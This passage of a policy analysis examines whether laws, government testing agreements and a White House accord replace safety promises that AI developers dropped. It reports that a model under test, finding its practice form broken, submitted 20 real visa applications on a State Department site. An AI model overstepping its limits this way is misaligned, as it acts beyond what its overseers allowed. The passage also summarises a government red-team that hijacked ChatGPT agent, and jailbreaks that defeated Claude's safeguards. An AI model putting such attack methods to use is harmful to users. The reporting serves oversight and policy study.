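However, Anthropic promised a notice once a model needed stronger protections than its baseline, while California's summaries are due on a set schedule and cover only risks from internal use. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might pose little danger while only Anthropic's staff can use it, so a summary might barely mention that ability. Anthropic must publish its assessment when it releases the model, and federal officials can read it then. The old promise could have given them an earlier warning, though it did not require Anthropic to send one before release.

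The more serious mismatch is that Anthropic promised to notify the federal government, but the summaries go to a state emergency office, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly allows the state to pass incident reports to the federal government but contains no similar provision for the summaries. New York's office will be able to send both kinds of document to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, but officials would still have to choose to share them.

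Which government learns of a dangerous model matters because federal agencies hold most of the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear or biological weapons is accurate. They also control exports and run counter-terrorism operations. A state emergency office can prepare for a disaster but can do little about a model that might help foreign terrorists cause one.

SB 53 gives federal officials one other way to find out. A developer may not stop safety staff from telling a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. This protection is valuable, but it relies on an employee who believes the danger is serious and is willing to risk reporting their employer, which a routine notice did not require.

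The law therefore replaced much of what the notice could have contained, but not the notice itself. Anthropic's softer plan to share evaluation details comes closer to having a legal substitute, because it too covered unreleased models. The company's plan to give government safety institutes its lists of worrying capabilities has no legal substitute.

No law replaces Anthropic's promise to publish information about breaches. California can fine a developer for breaking its framework or lying about it, but does not require the developer to announce the breach. The three-day delay in testing that Anthropic disclosed in 2024 would fall far short of a critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state.

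EU law only partly replaces the audits OpenAI promised. The EU's outside evaluators test a model themselves, which may well reveal more about its dangers than an audit would, but they don't necessarily check OpenAI's own reports. Researchers have a reasonable European substitute for the promised access, and the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. Neither helps the US government.

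### Promises that overlap with the law and survived

Anthropic dropped a promise that the law does not match and added one that overlaps heavily with it. In the same revision that removed the notice, it introduced its Risk Reports, whose contents GovAI found broadly consistent with what California requires in quarterly summaries and the EU requires in model reports. If developers dropped promises because the law made them redundant, the ones that overlap most with the law should have gone first.

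One explanation is that a promise takes less extra work to keep when it overlaps with a legal requirement. A company that must prepare a risk assessment for regulators can reuse much of that work in a public report. Compliance staff also have a reason to defend the work behind the report, because they now need the assessment whether or not the company publishes it. California's law doesn't provide similar support for a private notice to a federal agency, because companies don't have to write that notice for any other reason.

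A legal minimum can also weaken a voluntary promise. Microsoft reduced the number of discussions it promised to hold about improving its framework from two a year to one. It wrote in its changelog, quoted by Zhu, that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU both require a review at least once a year, so their rules neither replaced the second discussion nor prevented Microsoft from keeping it. This is a single example, and the discussions were internal, but it shows a developer citing the law as a reason to do less than it had promised.

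### Which came first, the law or the cut

OpenAI dropped promises from its framework on 15 April 2025, and xAI weakened its promise to notify law enforcement on 20 August. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law therefore could not have replaced OpenAI's dropped promises for more than eight months. Its 24-hour rule is a fairly good match for xAI's original promise, but the rule came into force more than four months after xAI weakened that promise.

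xAI may plausibly have stopped promising that outside specialists would attack its safeguards because EU rules had made the promise redundant. The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Two days earlier, xAI had announced that it would sign the Code's chapter on safety and security, which requires outside evaluations. It dropped its own promise soon afterwards. xAI has never said whether redundancy was the reason, and the Commission could not impose fines until a year after the duties took effect.

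Anthropic's revision is the only one of the three that clearly passes the timing test. It came on 24 February 2026, nearly eight weeks after SB 53 took effect and two months after Anthropic published its compliance framework, so the company knew what California required when it removed its promise to notify the US government. But SB 53 does not require that notice, so the timing is little evidence that the law replaced the promise.

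### Whether developers acted in anticipation

A defender of the redundancy view could reply that companies anticipate new laws. Their lobbyists and lawyers follow bills for months, so a company rewriting its policy might sensibly leave out promises it expects to become legal duties.

New American laws are a weak explanation for OpenAI's April 2025 revision, because California's SB 53 did not yet include reporting duties. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits, and then convened a group of experts to advise on a new approach (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The group did not publish its final report until June 2025. In April, SB 53 dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added reporting duties in July, and the Assembly amended the bill into its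 final form on 5 September (California Legislature, 2025).

The case that new laws replaced the voluntary promises is stronger in Europe. The third draft of the EU Code, published five weeks before OpenAI's revision, already called for independent outside assessments of the riskiest models, and OpenAI may have expected the final Code to require them. But OpenAI also dropped its promise of government access, even though it could have foreseen that the Code would not help American officials.

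By August 2025 xAI could have anticipated SB 53, since the reporting duties were already in the bill. But it could not be sure they would survive, because Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous attempt. Anthropic (2025) did not endorse the bill until 8 September, and Newsom signed it three weeks later.

Expecting new laws also doesn't explain why developers cut their promises when they did. A developer that expects a law to require the same thing next year gains almost nothing by dropping its promise now, and if the bill fails, outsiders are left with no assurance. Each of the three developers could have written that its promise would end when an equivalent legal duty took effect, but none did.

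Fear of fines is a better reason to act early than the belief that the law will make a promise redundant, but it would lead developers to cut the very promises that the law was not going to replace. The pattern at OpenAI fits both explanations about equally well, and OpenAI has not given either reason.

xAI's conduct just before the law took effect doesn't suggest a fear of fines. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 came into force, xAI published a version of its framework that mostly added or strengthened commitments. It made its deeper cuts the following June. One of them replaced a numerical limit on how often its models could give dishonest answers in a test with a general statement that it applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a term from the EU Code. Anyone could have compared the old limit with a test result. The new wording may satisfy a regulator who can ask for the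 details, but it tells the public much less.

### Rules on changing a framework

The laws also affect how much outsiders learn when a developer drops a promise. In California, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York will apply the same rule. Signatories to the EU Code must attach a changelog explaining how and why they changed the framework, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

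Zhu argues that these rules require the wrong thing. A justification gives the reason for a revision but need not identify each promise that changed. A developer could write several pages on why it had simplified its dealings with governments without mentioning that it would no longer notify them. The EU's rule is somewhat better because it requires developers to describe how the framework changed, but a general description may be enough. So far, California's rule has not visibly made developers' accounts more complete.

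In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises to keep a changelog as well as publish justifications, which is more than California requires. In the entry for 2 March 2026, the company wrote that it had revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can't tell from this whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

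Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and state whether it became stronger or weaker, so that readers can check the list against the text. More explanation is no substitute for such a list. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long but left most of the material changes unclear. A complete list would have taken a few pages and included a separate line for the missing notice to the US government.

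A marked-up copy would satisfy Zhu's proposed rule, but it buries important changes among punctuation corrections and may not show whether a promise has become stronger or weaker. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced, Anthropic did not publish the direction of two of the five material changes. A short list of the material changes and their directions, published with the marked-up copy, would solve both problems and take the developer very little effort.

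Such a duty would also have to cover voluntary policies. Anthropic treats its compliance framework as the one that California's law governs, so a rule limited to legally required frameworks might not have applied to the notice, which was in the voluntary policy. Covering voluntary policies might discourage some companies from publishing them, however. The EU's AI Office could start comparing signatories' updates without any new law, since it already receives them. But it can compare only what developers send it, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy could still disappear without the office noticing.

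## Whether agreements with governments replaced the voluntary promises

State laws did little for the federal government, which lost the notice that Anthropic had promised it. But federal officials can also learn about dangerous models through testing. Since August 2024, developers have agreed to let government scientists test new models, often before release. If officials learn everything from those tests that they would have learned from the notice, they lost little when Anthropic dropped the promise.

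### How the testing agreements work

The US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced its first two agreements on 29 August 2024, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It would also study with the companies how to measure and reduce risks, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The agreements are memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company could go back on its word and withhold a model without breaking the law.

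In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do and not just how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

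The developer and the government see the results, but NIST does not promise in either notice that anyone else will. Neither notice includes the text of an agreement, and NIST does not say who can end one. Presumably either side can, since the 2024 memoranda are not binding.

The UK has a similar body, the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and also depends on developers' cooperation. It is not a regulator, so it cannot block a release. Its tests could not replace Anthropic's notice, which was for a US government entity. They are more relevant to OpenAI's old promise of "government access", which did not specify a country.

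### What the two institutes found in ChatGPT agent

OpenAI described one such collaboration in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, published in September 2025. The American and British institutes looked at different risks in ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for its user.

CAISI studied whether an attacker could take control of the agent. OpenAI gave CAISI's engineers early access so that they could learn how the system worked, and they then attacked the released version. The engineers found two previously unknown security flaws. These seemed useless at first because OpenAI's other defences blocked them, but the engineers got past those defences by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent itself. The combination worked about half the time. In some circumstances it would have let an attacker control the computer the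 agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

The UK institute began testing the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in May, before either product came out. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the internal reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for dangerous content. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its filters or changing how it enforced its rules.

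Government testing can find flaws in a model, which merely notifying a government that the model is dangerous cannot do. OpenAI's security staff had an obvious use for the findings, which gives people inside the company a reason to support testing agreements that they don't have for notices. The tests also took place after OpenAI removed government access from its framework in April 2025, so at least in this case the practice continued after the promise was dropped.

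The account comes from OpenAI, however, which had an incentive to publicise flaws it had already fixed. It is harder to know how often government testers find problems that a company doesn't fix. The institutes were more open at first. They published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 the following month, each after the model's release. In the Claude report, they disclosed that publicly available jailbreaks had defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most of the American tests. That finding became public only because the institutes and the company were willing to publish it.

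### Testing compared with a notice

If both work as intended, a testing agreement tells officials far more than Anthropic's old promise did. The promise required only a notice when Anthropic concluded that a new model needed stronger protections, and that notice could have been brief and late. Under a testing agreement, government scientists can examine the model before release, with its safeguards removed, and check its answers about weapons against classified information.

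The notice did have one advantage, in that Anthropic had to report its own conclusion once it reached one. A company's staff can study a model for months, including during training, while outside testers usually have less time and look for particular dangers. They may miss something the company has already found, and they may never see a model that the company keeps for internal use. CAISI has tested unreleased models, but NIST's 2024 notice describes access in relation to a public release, and it is unclear whether a developer must submit a model it doesn't plan to release. Anthropic's promise applied whether or not it planned to release the model. Keeping Anthropic's notice alongside CAISI's testing would have been sensible, since the notice could help CAISI decide which models to test first.

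Critics often object that government testing is confidential. That objection is weak against the claim that testing replaced Anthropic's notice, which would also have been confidential, but much stronger against any claim that testing replaced promises to publish or to give independent researchers access. For example, a government agency's private test cannot give readers confidence in a company's published results unless the agency is free to contradict the company in public.

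The agreements also depend heavily on the administration in office. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the current director, Chris Fall, took over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job within four days.

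The renegotiation may have improved the agreements, but outsiders cannot check because they have not seen the old terms or the new ones. Moving a promise from a public framework into an unpublished agreement therefore makes later cuts much harder to detect.

### A confidential framework for reviewing models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating another voluntary arrangement, under which developers could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order did not let the government approve or block a release.

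The administration finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

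A coalition of advocacy groups asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups welcomed the effort to make AI safer but objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as the questions testers ask about weapons. There seems to be less reason to withhold which models the framework covers or what happens when a test goes badly. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the framework replaces any promise that a developer dropped.

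### Whether the dates fit

On timing alone, testing agreements explain the cuts at OpenAI and Anthropic better than the new state laws do. OpenAI dropped its promise of government access in April 2025, more than seven months after it signed its agreement with the US institute. Anthropic dropped its promise of notice in February 2026, almost eighteen months after signing.

The redundancy view is fairly convincing for OpenAI's promise of government access. OpenAI's agreement with the government covered the same recipient, at least in the United States, and roughly the same information. A careful company might still have waited to drop the promise, since the institute's future was uncertain in April 2025. The institute's evaluations were to build on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked in January. The redundancy view doesn't explain OpenAI's other cuts,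 because the agreement gave independent researchers no access, and checking the accuracy of OpenAI's own reports was not the government testers' job.

Anthropic's case is weaker because the company kept its promise of notice long after signing the agreement. Version 2.2 of its policy, published in May 2025, nearly nine months after the signing, still included the promise, so Anthropic evidently did not think then that the agreement made notice unnecessary. That may have changed before February 2026. CAISI might have added a duty of notice when it renegotiated the agreement, but NIST does not give the date or the new terms. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the president that February, which made it an odd time to start relying on the government's goodwill.

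A more plausible version of the redundancy view is that the agreement made the notice easy to forget. Anthropic's staff already had a regular channel to federal testers, so nobody may have felt a need to restore the notice to the rewritten policy. The agreement would then have removed a potential defender of the promise without fully replacing the promise itself, and the redundancy view and the constituency argument would both be partly right. The same could be true of Anthropic's plan to share its lists of worrying capabilities with government safety institutes, since it could send those lists through the existing channel.

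In August 2025, xAI weakened its promises to notify law enforcement and to have outsiders attack its safeguards. A government agreement cannot explain these cuts, because CAISI announced its agreement with xAI more than eight months later.

None of the three companies is known to have given a testing agreement as its reason, although saying that the government now tested the models directly would have been an easy and flattering explanation. This is weak evidence against the redundancy view, since the companies left many other changes unexplained too.

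### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

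1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
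4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment on board review is weaker, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets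 deadline for external auditor* says that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

These deadlines are for setting up the checks, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing them. A company could hire an auditor in December and still have no findings a year later. Anthropic and OpenAI may need to change little, since they already host private evaluators and the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor.

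The accord restores part of what OpenAI dropped in April 2025. OpenAI has again committed to independent outside checks, this time in a joint pledge with competitors and the president that it cannot rewrite alone. xAI also regains an outside check on its safeguards. But OpenAI's original audits were meant to check the accuracy of what the company published, and an auditor who confirms that a company's monitoring works has not necessarily done that.

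The auditors will also report to directors. Mascellino describes no requirement that companies publish the findings or send them to the government. If the constituency argument is right, reporting to directors may help the audits survive, because a permanent team and a board committee will depend on them. The accord would then protect outside scrutiny by making it a service to the company, and the public would benefit only if directors acted on the findings.

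### Demands for notice after an incident

The task force soon began asking for notices as well. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, one in May and the rest in August. The model was supposed to complete a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found and used the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications.

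Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. Its testing agreement with CAISI had not led to an earlier warning. Government scientists who test a model for dangerous abilities do not see everything it does in the company's own experiments.

The task force responded the next day that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional", but it did not specify any penalties or means of enforcement (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system through which developers give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting did not discuss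 any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Federal agencies have at least defined which incidents they want reported. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also set up channels for reporting near-misses. Hoefer warns that candid reports could be used against companies in court, which may discourage companies from sending them.

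This covers much that Anthropic's old promise did not, including the visa applications. But it does not restore the promise, because it is triggered by a control incident. Anthropic's promise was about models that could, for example, help a terrorist make a biological weapon, and such a model would cause no control incident if it had never disobeyed anyone.

The table compares the main dropped or weakened promises with the three kinds of arrangement. "Partly" means the arrangement provides some of the same information or scrutiny, or provides it to some of the same people.

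| Promise | Testing agreements | September accord | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: notice that a model needs stronger protections | Partly | No | No |
| Anthropic: public information on breaches of its policy | No | No | Partly, if an incident becomes public |
| Anthropic: experts' advice during assessments | Partly, from government experts | No | No |
| OpenAI: audits of its risk evaluations | No | Partly | No |
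| OpenAI: access for governments | Yes, for the US and UK | No | No |
| OpenAI: access for independent researchers | No | No | No |
| xAI: outside attacks on its safeguards | Partly, since May 2026 | Partly | No |
| xAI: "immediate" notice to law enforcement | No | No | Partly |

Governments fare much better in this table than the public or independent researchers. But even for governments, incident reporting is still mostly a demand. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found at the end of November that companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.
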